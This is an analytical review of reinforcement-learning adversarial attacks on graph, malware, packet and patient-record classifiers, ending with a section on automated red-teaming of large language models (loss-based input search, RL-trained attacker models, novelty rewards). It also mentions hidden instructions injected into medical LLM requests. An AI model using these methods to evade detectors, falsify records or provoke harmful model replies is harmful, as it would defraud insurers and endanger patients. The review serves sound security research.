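The score of a first node $a$ is the score of the best edge that starts there. If the predictions were exact, picking the best first node and then its best partner would always find the best edge. In practice, $Q_1$ has to predict how good a node's best partner is before the attack has looked for one. Splitting the choice into two steps reduces the computation needed for each decision, but not the number of possible edges.

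Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on many graphs. In the main version, the attacker received a reward at the end of each episode, 1 if the label flipped and −1 if it didn't, so it didn't need scores. The first victim models predicted whether a random graph had one, two or three separate parts. Unlike with text, a simple program can check the true answer, and the researchers rejected any change that altered it, so every successful attack was a real mistake by the victim model.

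The experiment covered three sizes of graph and four versions of the victim, twelve combinations in all. On 150 new graphs per size, with no queries allowed, the victims' average accuracy was 97% without an attack, 83% after random changes and 59% after the policy's changes. The policy beat random changes in all twelve cases. This is strong evidence that the policy had learned something general about the victims' mistakes.

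When the attacker could query the victim about each graph, a genetic search beat the policy in all twelve cases, though usually by a few percentage points. The search had more information because it used scores and could test up to about 1,000 altered graphs for each original. The paper doesn't give the number of queries used to train the policy, so the two methods' total queries can't be compared.

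A second test used three citation networks and a graph of financial transactions. The attacker could delete only one edge within two steps of the target node, and Dai and colleagues also tried every allowed deletion to find the greatest possible fall in accuracy. The policy, again without queries, achieved 55% to 93% of that fall on nodes not used for training, while random deletion achieved 15% to 46%. In one of the citation networks, a paper has four links on average, so few deletions are available. An attacker who can make queries could probably try every allowed deletion for most nodes, so the policy is useful here mainly to an attacker who can't.

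Later work has produced stronger attacks, but not always by choosing changes better. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that ReWatt outperforms RL-S2V, and that ReWatt's developers attribute this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges. A random attack with the same balance might also improve.

### Changes that leave a program working

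An image with changed pixel values is still an image, but most changes to a program file break it. A malware detector often sees only a list of features, such as the system functions a program refers to. An attacker who alters that list directly may create one that no working program could produce. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, call this the inverse mapping problem. Adding a feature requires adding real code, and removing one may stop the program from doing its main task.

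Each action therefore has to be a complete change to the file that preserves what the program does. An attack fails if the file evades the detector but no longer runs, just as an attack on a film review fails if the edits really make the review negative. Packets have the same constraint. They contain checksums, which are numbers calculated from their contents, so one change forces others that may also affect the classifier's output. An attacker also controls only the packets it sends, not the replies.

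Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to evade a detector for Windows programs using only its labels. The agents could make up to ten changes per file. Each of four agents trained on a different collection of malware, then attacked 200 new files from the same collection, leaving out those the detector already missed. The agents succeeded on 10% to 24% of the files, compared with 9% to 23% for random choice among the same actions. In three collections the gap was one percentage point, or about two files. In the fourth it was three points, which could easily be chance with so few files.

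In successful attacks, the agents typically needed slightly fewer changes than random choice did. But each agent had made 50,000 changes in training, with a query after every change. Even if an agent saved one query on every later file, it would need 50,000 files to make up for the queries used in training. The conditions also favoured the agents, because their state contained the features that the detector used. Learning may have been unable to help much, because an agent chose only the type of change and the details were random.

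Anderson and colleagues also ran ten of the altered files, and only eight still worked, although every action was supposed to preserve function. Ten files are too few to reliably estimate how often the changes break a file, but the true success rates are probably lower than reported.

In *Deep PackGen*, Hore, Shah and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that label network packets as benign or malicious. They trained one agent for each of five types of malicious traffic, using three classifiers of their own as surrogates. An agent's reward grew with the number of surrogates it fooled. Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes of up to 30 steps, so it may have needed as many as 4.5 million classifications from the surrogates, but it needed none from the classifiers under attack.

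The agents had an average success rate of 66.4% against new classifiers and new packets from the same dataset, and 39.8% on data from another network. In the first test, the average was 98% against decision trees but 45% against deep neural networks. A decision tree's output can change when a single value crosses a threshold, so almost any sequence of allowed changes might fool it. Hore and colleagues report no random or greedy baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 66.4% is due to learning. They checked altered packets in a packet analyser, but this can't show that the receiving machine would respond as before.

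McFadden and colleagues designed a much better comparison. They point out that new attacks on malware detectors often introduce both new changes to the malware and a new way of choosing among them, so nobody can tell which caused the improvement. They gave every attack the same function-preserving changes and the same access to the target. Each attack could get detailed information from a surrogate model but only labels from the target.

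REPLICANT trains two policies on the surrogate. One decides whether to submit the current version of the program or change it further, and the other chooses the change. The attack rules out changes that would conflict with earlier ones or add nothing new. The surrogate was trained on different data from the target, so the attacker didn't need access to the target's training data.

REPLICANT had an average success rate of 78.8% across seven Android malware detectors. This was 20.9% to 39.2% higher in relative terms than the earlier attacks, which implies that those averaged roughly 57% to 65%. McFadden and colleagues also report that REPLICANT was the most query-efficient. All the attacks had the same actions available, so REPLICANT most likely did better because it chose better actions.

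They then compared two ways to use a surrogate. An attacker can create files that evade the surrogate and send those files to the target, or apply the trained policy to the target. Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, applying the policy raised the success rate by 82% in relative terms. Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the policy can keep changing a file after the target rejects it.

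### Where learning has been shown to help

The studies differ most in their baselines and in how they account for training:

| Study | Inputs | Baseline with the same changes | Queries used for training | Policy tested on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues, with scores | Sentences | PWWS, genetic, particle swarm | None beforehand | No, starts afresh |
| Sabir and colleagues | Emails, tweets, reviews, comments | None | Not counted | Yes |
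| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | Reviews, news | Same generator before reinforcement learning | Not counted | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | Graphs | Random, genetic, exhaustive | Not counted | Yes |
| Anderson and colleagues | Windows programs | Random | 50,000 per agent, not counted | Yes |
| Hore and colleagues | Packets | None | Surrogates only | Yes |
| McFadden and colleagues | Android apps | Earlier attacks | Surrogate only | Yes |

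The evidence that a trained policy chooses changes better than a ranking does is strongest for graphs and Android apps, where the attacker had no scores for the new input. A saliency ranking is impossible there because it needs a score for every word or edge, while a policy can use what it learned elsewhere. If the victim's owner charges for queries or watches for them, training on a surrogate also removes most of the objection to the number of queries training takes, though the attacker still has to build the surrogate.

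When a text attacker has scores, no paper in this group shows that a trained policy chooses better than a ranking with the same substitutes and the same total number of queries. Learning during the attack has better support, since BBA beat both PWWS and TextFooler when it used their substitutes. On Windows programs, learned choice performed about the same as random choice, and the comparison is still missing for packets.

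## How are patient records made of diagnosis codes attacked?

In these attacks, a patient record is a list of hospital visits in chronological order. Each visit contains a set of codes, mostly from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), which gives every diagnosis its own number. The order of codes within a visit doesn't matter. Codes often repeat across visits because doctors record a chronic illness each time.

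The victim model is usually a risk predictor. It estimates from the record the probability that the patient will develop a certain disease, and classifies the patient as positive if that probability exceeds a threshold. The attacker tries to push the probability across the threshold by changing a few codes. Bad replacements are harder to spot in a record than in a film review, because spotting them takes medical knowledge.

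The first attacks on patient records needed access to the model's internals. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) altered numerical vital signs and laboratory results to find the entries that a prediction depends on. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack that works on codes. Ye and colleagues describe MedAttacker as the first black-box attack on models that make predictions from patient records.

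### How MedAttacker chooses a code

MedAttacker combines a ranking with reinforcement learning. It searches separately for each patient, building a new policy each time. The policy assigns a probability to each visit and to each code within a visit.

The text attack by Zang and colleagues starts with equal probabilities, but MedAttacker starts with scores from the victim model. For visit $t$, it submits the record up to and including that visit, then the record up to the visit before, and takes the difference:

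$$\xi_t = F([v_1, \dots, v_t]) - F([v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}]).$$

This is the visit's contribution score, where $F$ is the model's probability for the disease and $v_t$ is the set of codes from visit $t$. For each code, MedAttacker calculates the usual saliency score by removing the code from the full record.

It then scales the contribution scores to add up to 1 across the visits, and the saliency scores to add up to 1 within each visit. (Some scores may be negative, and Ye and colleagues don't specify how they turn those into probabilities.)

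Suppose a model gives an empty record a probability of 0.20, the first visit alone 0.30, the first two visits 0.55 and all three 0.70. The visits' contribution scores are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15, so the attack starts by choosing among the visits with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If the second visit has two codes with saliency scores of 0.06 and 0.02, the attack chooses between them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The chance of picking the first code is therefore 0.50 × 0.75 = 37.5%.

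The attack then runs in episodes:

1. Draw a visit, then a code within it.
2. Test up to ten substitutes from the same clinical category, and keep the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label.
3. Repeat until the label flips or the attack has changed the maximum number of codes.
4. Use the changes in score as rewards to update the policy, and start a new episode.

As printed, the formula for the second step picks the substitute that raises the score most. This is right for a patient the model correctly classifies as negative, but it would raise a positive patient's score even further, so the sign presumably depends on the patient's label.

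The update uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0.95. Because the attack picks a visit and then a code, the probability of an action is a product, and its logarithm splits into two terms:

$$\nabla_\Theta J \approx \sum_{\ell} G_\ell \left[ \nabla_\Theta \log p^{\text{visit}}_\ell + \nabla_\Theta \log p^{\text{code}}_\ell \right].$$

$G_\ell$ is the return from step $\ell$, and $\Theta$ contains all the probabilities in the policy. If three changes lower the score by 0.05, 0.20 and 0.12, their returns are 0.348, 0.314 and 0.120. The first change gets the most credit although it lowered the score the least, so even a useless change can get credit if it comes first.

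### Three changes to a heart-failure record

Ye and colleagues illustrate the attack with a patient who has six visits and 23 codes. HiTANet, one of the victim models, gave this patient a 0.70 probability of heart failure. MedAttacker made three replacements:

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, lower back pain | 723.8, a neck complaint |
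| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

The score fell to 0.33, and HiTANet classified the patient as negative.

Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy finds codes closely related to heart failure. Alcohol abuse fits that description, but lower back pain doesn't obviously fit it. The attack also left unchanged a code in visit 4 for high blood pressure, a well-known risk factor for heart failure. The codes that move a model's score don't have to be the ones that matter medically. Ye and colleagues don't report how much each replacement contributed to the fall, so most of it may have come from the alcohol code.

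The same record also shows why patient records can be hard to attack. Alcohol abuse appears in visits 2, 3 and 4, and lower back pain in visits 1 and 5. Removing one copy of a code may barely change the score while the others remain, so a code can have a low saliency score even if the model relies on it heavily. In the film review, "dull" and "tedious" masked each other's effect in the same way. The contribution scores partly avoid this problem because they credit a repeated diagnosis to the first visit where it appears, before the model has processed the other copies.

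### Does MedAttacker beat a ranking?

The experiments used three sets of insurance claims, with 1,848 test patients for heart failure, 1,686 for kidney disease and 1,431 for dementia. The victims were Retain, a recurrent network; SAnD, a transformer; and HiTANet, which also uses the timing of visits. In the main test, an attack could change up to five codes in 20 visits. Ye and colleagues adapted attacks on text by treating each code as a word and each visit as a sentence, and gave the ranking attacks PWWS's way of choosing substitutes. These are the success rates, averaged over the three models:

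| Attack | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| PWWS, ranking by saliency only | 8.19% | 11.68% | 11.86% |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | 9.34% | 11.37% | 10.76% |
| PWWS | 10.52% | 14.33% | 14.91% |
| MedAttacker | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |

The rates count every test patient, including those whom the model already misclassified, so they equal the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

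MedAttacker has the highest average on all three datasets, but on kidney disease its lead over PWWS is just 11 successful attacks, added up over the three models. The totals for each victim model show where its advantage comes from:

| Victim model | Attacks | MedAttacker successes | PWWS successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 4,965 | 1,179 | 1,060 |
| Retain | 4,965 | 525 | 520 |
| SAnD | 4,965 | 345 | 368 |

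On the two models other than HiTANet, PWWS had 18 more successes in total than MedAttacker. MedAttacker's lead on HiTANet is probably too large to be chance, and Ye and colleagues suggest that choosing the visit first helps against models that use timing. The results for the other two models don't support their broader claim that MedAttacker generalises best. They report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, although the attack is random. They also don't report how many patient records each attack succeeded on where the other failed, which would allow a more precise comparison.

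Zang and colleagues' attack did worse than PWWS in all nine combinations of dataset and model. It had matched or beaten PWWS in their own tests on text, but those tests compared attacks under the same query limits. With diagnosis codes, each patient has about 850 possible replacements, and the attack has to learn both which codes to change and which substitutes work.

### What learning contributes

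Ye and colleagues also removed one part of MedAttacker at a time, in attacks on HiTANet with the heart-failure data:

| Version | Success rate | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 23.05% | – |
| Equal probabilities at the start | 22.19% | 16 |
| No separate choice of visit | 20.83% | 41 |
| Substitutes drawn at random | 18.02% | 93 |

Testing the substitutes matters most. Without it, MedAttacker did slightly worse than Zang and colleagues' attack, which had a success rate of 18.78% in the same test, so the other two improvements don't explain its lead over that attack. PWWS also did much better, as it had on text, when its ranking took the effect of substitutes into account.

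Like Zang and colleagues' study, the MedAttacker paper leaves out the most important comparison, which is with a version of the attack that never updates its initial probabilities. If that version did as well as MedAttacker, reinforcement learning would have contributed nothing.

The learning rate of only 0.001 gives some reason to suspect this. If the policy stores its probabilities as logits and takes plain gradient steps, a code's odds within the visit would rise by at most 20%, even if the code were chosen in each of 500 episodes with a return of 0.37 every time. The policy would learn faster if it stored the probabilities directly, but Ye and colleagues don't specify which it does.

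### The missing query count

Neither the 2021 preprint nor the shorter version that Ye and colleagues published in 2022 reports any query counts. Both mention a setting $l = 500$ without defining it. If this is the number of episodes, a failed attack would use up to

$$500 \text{ episodes} \times 5 \text{ changes} \times 10 \text{ substitutes} = 25{,}000 \text{ queries},$$

plus about a hundred for the initial scores. At up to eleven queries per code, PWWS would need about 930 queries for an average heart-failure record, 970 for kidney disease and 1,040 for dementia. MedAttacker would then use about 25 times as many queries on a typical failed attack, and most of its attacks fail.

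The extra queries could explain its advantage over PWWS even if learning contributes nothing. They would also be enough for much more thorough searches. For the heart-failure record, a greedy attack would need about 4,150 queries, and a beam search that keeps seven altered records at a time would need about 24,000. Ye and colleagues tested neither, so their comparison doesn't show whether a policy chooses codes better than a search with the same number of queries.

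### Few successes, or strict limits?

Risk models may be less robust than a success rate of 12% to 15% suggests. Wang and colleagues fooled a model of patient records with an average of one change, using a greedy search that could add or remove any diagnosis code at any visit. The data and models differed, but the limits on changes probably explain much of the gap. MedAttacker can only exchange one diagnosis for a related one, so it can't add a serious illness to a healthy patient's record. If a model treats related codes alike, the exchange barely changes its prediction.

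MedAttacker also did better with looser limits. Against HiTANet on heart failure, raising the limit from 5 changes to 15 increased its success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. With the limit still at 5 changes, using 40 visits instead of 20 increased it to 31.33%. The preprint describes the 20 visits as those the attacker can access, while the published version describes them as the maximum in a test record. If the published version is right, HiTANet also received more of the record in the 40-visit test, which might have affected its predictions.

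Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models on transformers because MedAttacker succeeded less than 5% of the time against SAnD, a transformer, on heart failure and dementia. But on kidney disease, it succeeded 12.93% of the time against SAnD and 8.84% against Retain. PWWS showed the same pattern, so a transformer's advantage seems to depend on the disease or the dataset.

### LAVA: when the attacker sees the model

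LAVA is a white-box attack that combines saliency scores with the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of the record. It is designed to change few codes and avoid detection. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* reports that LAVA reduced a model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.50 to 0.08. This measure summarises how well a model identifies the patients who become ill without raising false alarms.

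Ye and colleagues compared LAVA with MedAttacker on Retain. I have put PWWS's results from the main test beside theirs:

| Attack | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA (white-box) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
| PWWS | 8.77% | 9.13% | 14.26% |
| MedAttacker | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |

LAVA, a white-box attack, did best on two datasets, but both black-box attacks beat it on dementia. This may be because even exact gradients can be a poor guide to replacing symbols, as Lei and colleagues found with text. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that the smaller dementia dataset led to inaccurate gradients. That is less likely, because a white-box attacker calculates the trained model's gradient exactly, however little data the model learned from. A white-box attacker could also run PWWS, so the result shows a weakness of LAVA, not an advantage of having less access.

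LAVA did far more damage when Watson and Al Moubayed ran it against the same type of network in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. Accuracy fell from 81% to 43% when the model predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, and from 73% to 44% when it predicted high blood pressure. Those falls of 38 and 29 percentage points are two to three times as large as the ones in the table, so a success rate measured on one dataset under one set of limits is a poor guide to the rate under others.

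Watson and Al Moubayed then tried to detect the altered records. They calculated how much each entry contributed to the model's prediction and trained a small network to recognise the contributions typical of LAVA. It classified records correctly 77% of the time on the first dataset and 81% on the second. The detector would be hard to use if attacks are rare. If one record in a thousand were altered and the detector were right 77% of the time on both altered and genuine records, it would wrongly flag about 230 genuine records for every altered record in the data.

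An attacker can also target a model's explanations of its predictions. *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, by Razmi, Lou and colleagues, altered vital signs and laboratory results so that the prediction stayed the same but the explanation changed. A detector built for ordinary attacks on patient records failed to catch this attack. The method needs the model's gradients and works on numerical data, so it can't be directly applied to black-box attacks on diagnosis codes.

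### SurvAttack: changing who looks most urgent

A hospital may care more about who will become ill first than about whether a patient will become ill. Survival models predict the time until an event and so rank patients by urgency. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four such models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The patient records contain drug codes as well as diagnosis codes, with an average of 66 codes over five visits.

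For many patients, the event never appears in the data, because the study ended or they left the hospital. These patients are called censored, and all that is known is that they had no kidney injury up to a certain date. The usual measure of a ranking, the C-index, therefore uses only the pairs of patients whose true order is known:

$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tied pairs}}{\text{pairs whose true order is known}}.$$

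Suppose Ann has a kidney injury on day 2 and Ben on day 5, while Cal leaves on day 4 without one. Ann comes before both Ben and Cal, but nobody knows whether Ben comes before Cal. If the model predicts day 3 for Ann, day 6 for Ben and day 2 for Cal, it orders one of the two known pairs correctly, so $C = 0.5$. Random guessing also gives 0.5 on average, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

SurvAttack can remove, replace or add codes. To find replacements and additions, it looks up a code's siblings, which are the other codes under the same heading in a medical classification. It keeps only siblings that often occur in records containing the original code, with a threshold of 0.75. This rules out pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are siblings but rarely occur in the same patient.

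The attack scores every possible removal and addition by

$$h = \Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda\, \text{SI}},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in the predicted survival time, SI is the similarity between the altered and original records, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, and SI is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. SurvAttack works through the actions in order of their scores. When it reaches a removal, it also tries replacing the code. It keeps a change if the prediction moves in the desired direction and the similarity stays at 0.90 or above, and it stops once the prediction reaches its target or the similarity limit prevents further progress.

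Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues call this a greedy algorithm, but it ranks the actions only once, on the original record, as PWWS does. The attack doesn't use reinforcement learning. They didn't compare it with MedAttacker, so we can't tell from their results whether a ranking or a policy works better on patient records.

### Where the fall in the C-index comes from

To damage the ranking of a whole group, the attack first makes every censored patient look more urgent. It then makes the patients who did have a kidney injury look less urgent than all of them, and tries to reverse the order within that second group as well. (As printed, the procedure would put the second group in the correct order, so it presumably runs through the patients in the opposite direction.)

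Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 2,984 censored patients and 565 with an observed kidney injury. For two of the models, N-MTLR and DeepHit, the column headings in their results seem to be in the wrong order. Three of the four figures before the attack cover the same patients and must be equal, but the equal ones appear under the wrong headings. With the columns reordered, the C-index was as follows:

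| Victim model | All patients, no attack | Adapted TextBugger | Adapted PWWS | SurvAttack | Observed patients only, no attack | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.7107 | 0.1132 | 0.0980 | 0.0841 | 0.5485 | 0.4552 |
| DeepSurv | 0.6934 | 0.0862 | 0.0738 | 0.0569 | 0.5504 | 0.4126 |
| N-MTLR | 0.6242 | 0.0111 | 0.3020 | 0.0595 | 0.5170 | 0.3926 |
| DeepHit | 0.6527 | 0.0780 | 0.0645 | 0.0644 | 0.5589 | 0.4809 |

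This order also matches the fall of 56.47 points that they report for N-MTLR.

SurvAttack almost completely reversed the ranking of all patients, but in most cases the adapted text attacks did too. On N-MTLR, the adapted TextBugger did more damage than SurvAttack, unless its reported score of 0.0111 is a misprint. On DeepHit, SurvAttack and the adapted PWWS were practically tied. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues report that SurvAttack outperforms the other attacks, and it usually does, but often by a small margin.

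The collapse also depends on the mix of patients. The test set has up to 1.69 million pairs of one observed and one censored patient, but only about 159,000 pairs of two observed patients. The attacker can therefore reverse most of the ranking just by moving the two groups past each other. When the test included only observed patients, the C-index fell from between 0.52 and 0.56, slightly better than chance, to between 0.39 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues consider this observed-only test the closest to a real hospital, where the attacker already has some idea of who is most urgent.

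The attack also bases its instructions for each patient on whether and when the kidney injury really happened. Old records contain this information, but an outsider attacking predictions about current patients would have to guess it.

### Would a clinician believe the altered record?

In several studies of attacks on text, people judged the altered reviews. Neither Ye and colleagues, who built MedAttacker, nor Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, who built SurvAttack, report showing an altered record to a clinician. To keep the record believable, MedAttacker relies on the substitute code's category, and SurvAttack relies on sibling codes, co-occurrence and a similarity network.

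A shared category is only a weak guarantee that two codes have similar clinical meanings. In the heart-failure example, the altered record lists alcohol dependence in remission at visit 2 but alcohol abuse at visits 3 and 4. A relapse could explain this, so the record isn't impossible, but remission and current abuse mean different things to a doctor assessing the patient's heart.

SurvAttack's co-occurrence filter works better for additions than for replacements. If most patients with one code also have another, adding the second to a record that contains the first looks normal. But a replacement should be a code that often appears in place of the original, and two codes that usually occur together don't meet that requirement.

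The similarity network learned to represent records by predicting survival, so it may miss changes that a clinician would notice but that have little bearing on survival times. In one record of 44 codes, SurvAttack removed two, replaced four and added five, and the network still gave the original and altered versions a similarity of 0.96. A doctor would not consider a new diagnosis of heart attack a subtle change, yet it was the diagnosis SurvAttack added most often, in 12.4% of attacks.

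Two slips in the paper suggest that nobody with clinical training checked the codes closely. It labels code 427 as heart failure, but in ICD-9 that code covers irregular heart rhythms. It also cites a co-occurrence figure for two blood-pressure drugs to justify swapping one sedative for another.

Even when an altered record is believable, a changed prediction may not be a mistake by the model. Readers can check a film review's true label after an attack. The label of a patient record is what later happened to the patient, which editing old codes can't change, but a patient who really had the altered history might have had a different risk. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. If the attacker adds a heart attack to a record and the model then predicts an earlier kidney injury, the model is responding correctly to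 false information.

A better test of robustness would use only changes that clinicians agree shouldn't affect the risk. In a heart-failure model, replacing lower back pain with a neck complaint might qualify, but replacing alcohol abuse with alcohol abuse in remission probably wouldn't. Without such expert rules, it is hard to tell a model's mistake from a reasonable response to a changed patient record, though Bao and colleagues regard the need for them as a drawback because writing them for every application takes a lot of work.

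Some recent work examines clinical plausibility more closely. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) tested six attacks on a system that chooses which questions to ask a patient before making a diagnosis, and checked the altered answers against medical constraints. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) grades its attacks by clinical plausibility, with typing errors and misinformation from patients ranked highest and logic puzzles lowest. On that scale, a single MedAttacker replacement could pass for a coding error, but five replacements chosen after thousands of queries wouldn't occur by accident.

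Tests with random errors show how well a model handles careless data entry, but not how well it resists attackers. *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) corrupted 5% to 20% of the structured data in patient records at random and found that its model held up better than others. In Ye and colleagues' tests, random replacements succeeded on about 1% of patients, while chosen ones succeeded on 12% to 15%.

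Accidental errors can still greatly reduce the performance of other systems. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions by searching hospital records. Their average success rate fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% when the records or questions contained non-adversarial noise, such as faulty values.

### Who would alter the codes?

The most obvious motive for an attack is money. Diagnosis codes help determine what an insurer pays, and Ye and colleagues' data came from insurance claims. Watson and Al Moubayed, citing Finlayson and colleagues among others, describe fraud as already pervasive in US healthcare, with institutions inflating costs and doctors billing for as much as possible. If a model decides which treatments an insurer covers, the people who enter the codes have a reason to learn which codes make approval more likely. Drug companies may have similar incentives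 where models help assess the results of clinical trials. Watson and Al Moubayed cite an estimate that the median revenue from a single cancer drug is $1.67 billion.

These motives fit the published attacks only partly. A doctor who wants a higher payment can choose among several defensible codes for today's visit, which resembles MedAttacker's choice within a category. But the doctor can't easily change the codes from a visit two years ago, because the insurer already has them. SurvAttack made 63% of its additions in the most recent visit, which contains 34 of the 44 codes in the paper's example. An attacker limited to that visit might therefore still do considerable damage, but neither study tested this.

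A hospital seeking approval for a treatment would make patients look sicker, while a patient applying for insurance might want to look healthier. MedAttacker's results combine both kinds of attack. Against HiTANet, it succeeded on 384 patients in the dementia test set. If the test set had the same share of positive patients as the full dataset, a quarter, only about 358 patients were positive, so some of the attacks must have made patients without dementia look as if they would develop it. Separate success rates would show which kind of fraud a model is more vulnerable to.

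An attacker who can freely edit old records hardly needs an adversarial attack, because even a perfect model gives wrong predictions from a false history. Against that attacker, the hospital has to protect the records themselves, for instance by logging every change and comparing codes with doctors' notes and test results. A more robust model helps mainly against attackers who can change only a few codes and have to keep them plausible.

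Attackers can also use software that sits between the doctor and the model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used 1,200 patient notes to test attacks in which a third party secretly adds instructions to a doctor's request. The aims included increasing prescriptions of a particular painkiller and producing long lists of unnecessary scans. Someone could profit from these changes without altering any codes in the record.

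## What changes when the model under test is a large language model?

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a large language model writes text. There is no label to flip, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a failure, such as an insulting reply or a leaked phone number. The tester then needs a score for how close a reply came to failing.

Attacks on language models often have no original input either. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, note that adversarial attacks typically alter an existing input, whereas red teaming (testing a model by trying to provoke failures) focuses on writing new ones. Without an original input, there is no change for a perturbation budget to limit, and the nearest equivalent is a penalty for unnatural text.

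### Token probabilities as the score

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the provider exposes token probabilities, a tester can choose a target text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and measure how likely the model is to write it after the input $x$:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

If the three tokens of a target have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 3.22. Changing the input so that the first probability rises to 0.2 lowers the loss to 2.53, even if the model still writes something else. The tester can therefore search for better inputs with the same kinds of methods used against classifiers.

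Many such methods exist, but their developers tested them with different models and losses, so it was hard to tell which searched best. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents an open-source framework that splits every attack into four parts: the model, the loss, the search method, and the inputs with their targets. Researchers can change one part, such as the search method, and keep the others fixed.

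Ben-Tov and Sharif used TROPT to compare 14 search methods on four open models, giving each method the same loss and compute limit. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached. PAL did best, with an average rank of about 3, while GCG, the usual choice in benchmarks, averaged about 4.5. Both use the model's gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. RAL, a copy of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, still ranked about 5.

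RAL performed about as well as GCG without using any gradient. Their ranks differed by less than 1.48, the threshold for statistical significance. Using a gradient did help PAL, which ranked about two places ahead of RAL.

These ranks don't show how much the methods' losses differed, and methods given equal compute can still use different numbers of queries. Loss seems to be a reasonable proxy for success, because ranking the methods by graded replies gave a similar order (rank correlation 0.90). In a separate comparison of attack setups, the most successful one worked mainly because of human-written text rather than the search.

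TROPT leaves out attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so its comparisons can't show whether a trained policy beats a search.

### A language model as the attacker

When the model under test returns only text, a second model can grade the reply. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, ask the grader a yes-or-no question about the reply and use its probability of "yes" as the score. If that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the attacker is getting closer to success. The score comes from the tester's own grader, so the attacker doesn't need probabilities from the model under test.

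The attacker's policy can also be a language model. Its state is the text written so far, each action is the next token, and the reward comes after the grader has scored the victim's reply. A question of 20 tokens therefore takes 20 actions but only one query. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of that length, and nearly all of them are nonsense, so starting from a model that already writes fluently makes the search feasible.

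Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach to test a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive replies. Before any training, their attacker wrote half a million questions, and a classifier rated 3.7% of the replies as offensive. Training the attacker with the reward $-\log(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, raised this share to over 40%. But the attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible".

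### Why the policy repeats itself

Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the attacker's starting point. Hong and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the grade of the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. For a given test input $x$ with average grade $R(x)$, the best policy is

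$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two questions were equally likely at the start and receive grades of 0.9 and 0.8. The best policy generates the first question 2.7 times as often as the second when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.01$. A large $\beta$ preserves variety but keeps the attacker close to the starting model, which is bad at finding failures.

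Training can collapse even when two questions have equal grades. Hong and colleagues argue that it reinforces whichever successful questions it happens to find first, and that nothing in the objective rewards looking for others. They therefore added a bonus for randomness and two novelty rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

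One novelty reward $B_i$ falls when a question shares word sequences with earlier ones. The other falls when the question is similar in meaning to earlier ones, as measured by embeddings. In tests on small models, this method produced more varied questions than ordinary reinforcement learning and at least as many toxic replies. The randomness bonus alone had little effect. A policy can be random and still choose among the same few questions, whereas a novelty reward depends on what the attacker has already tried.

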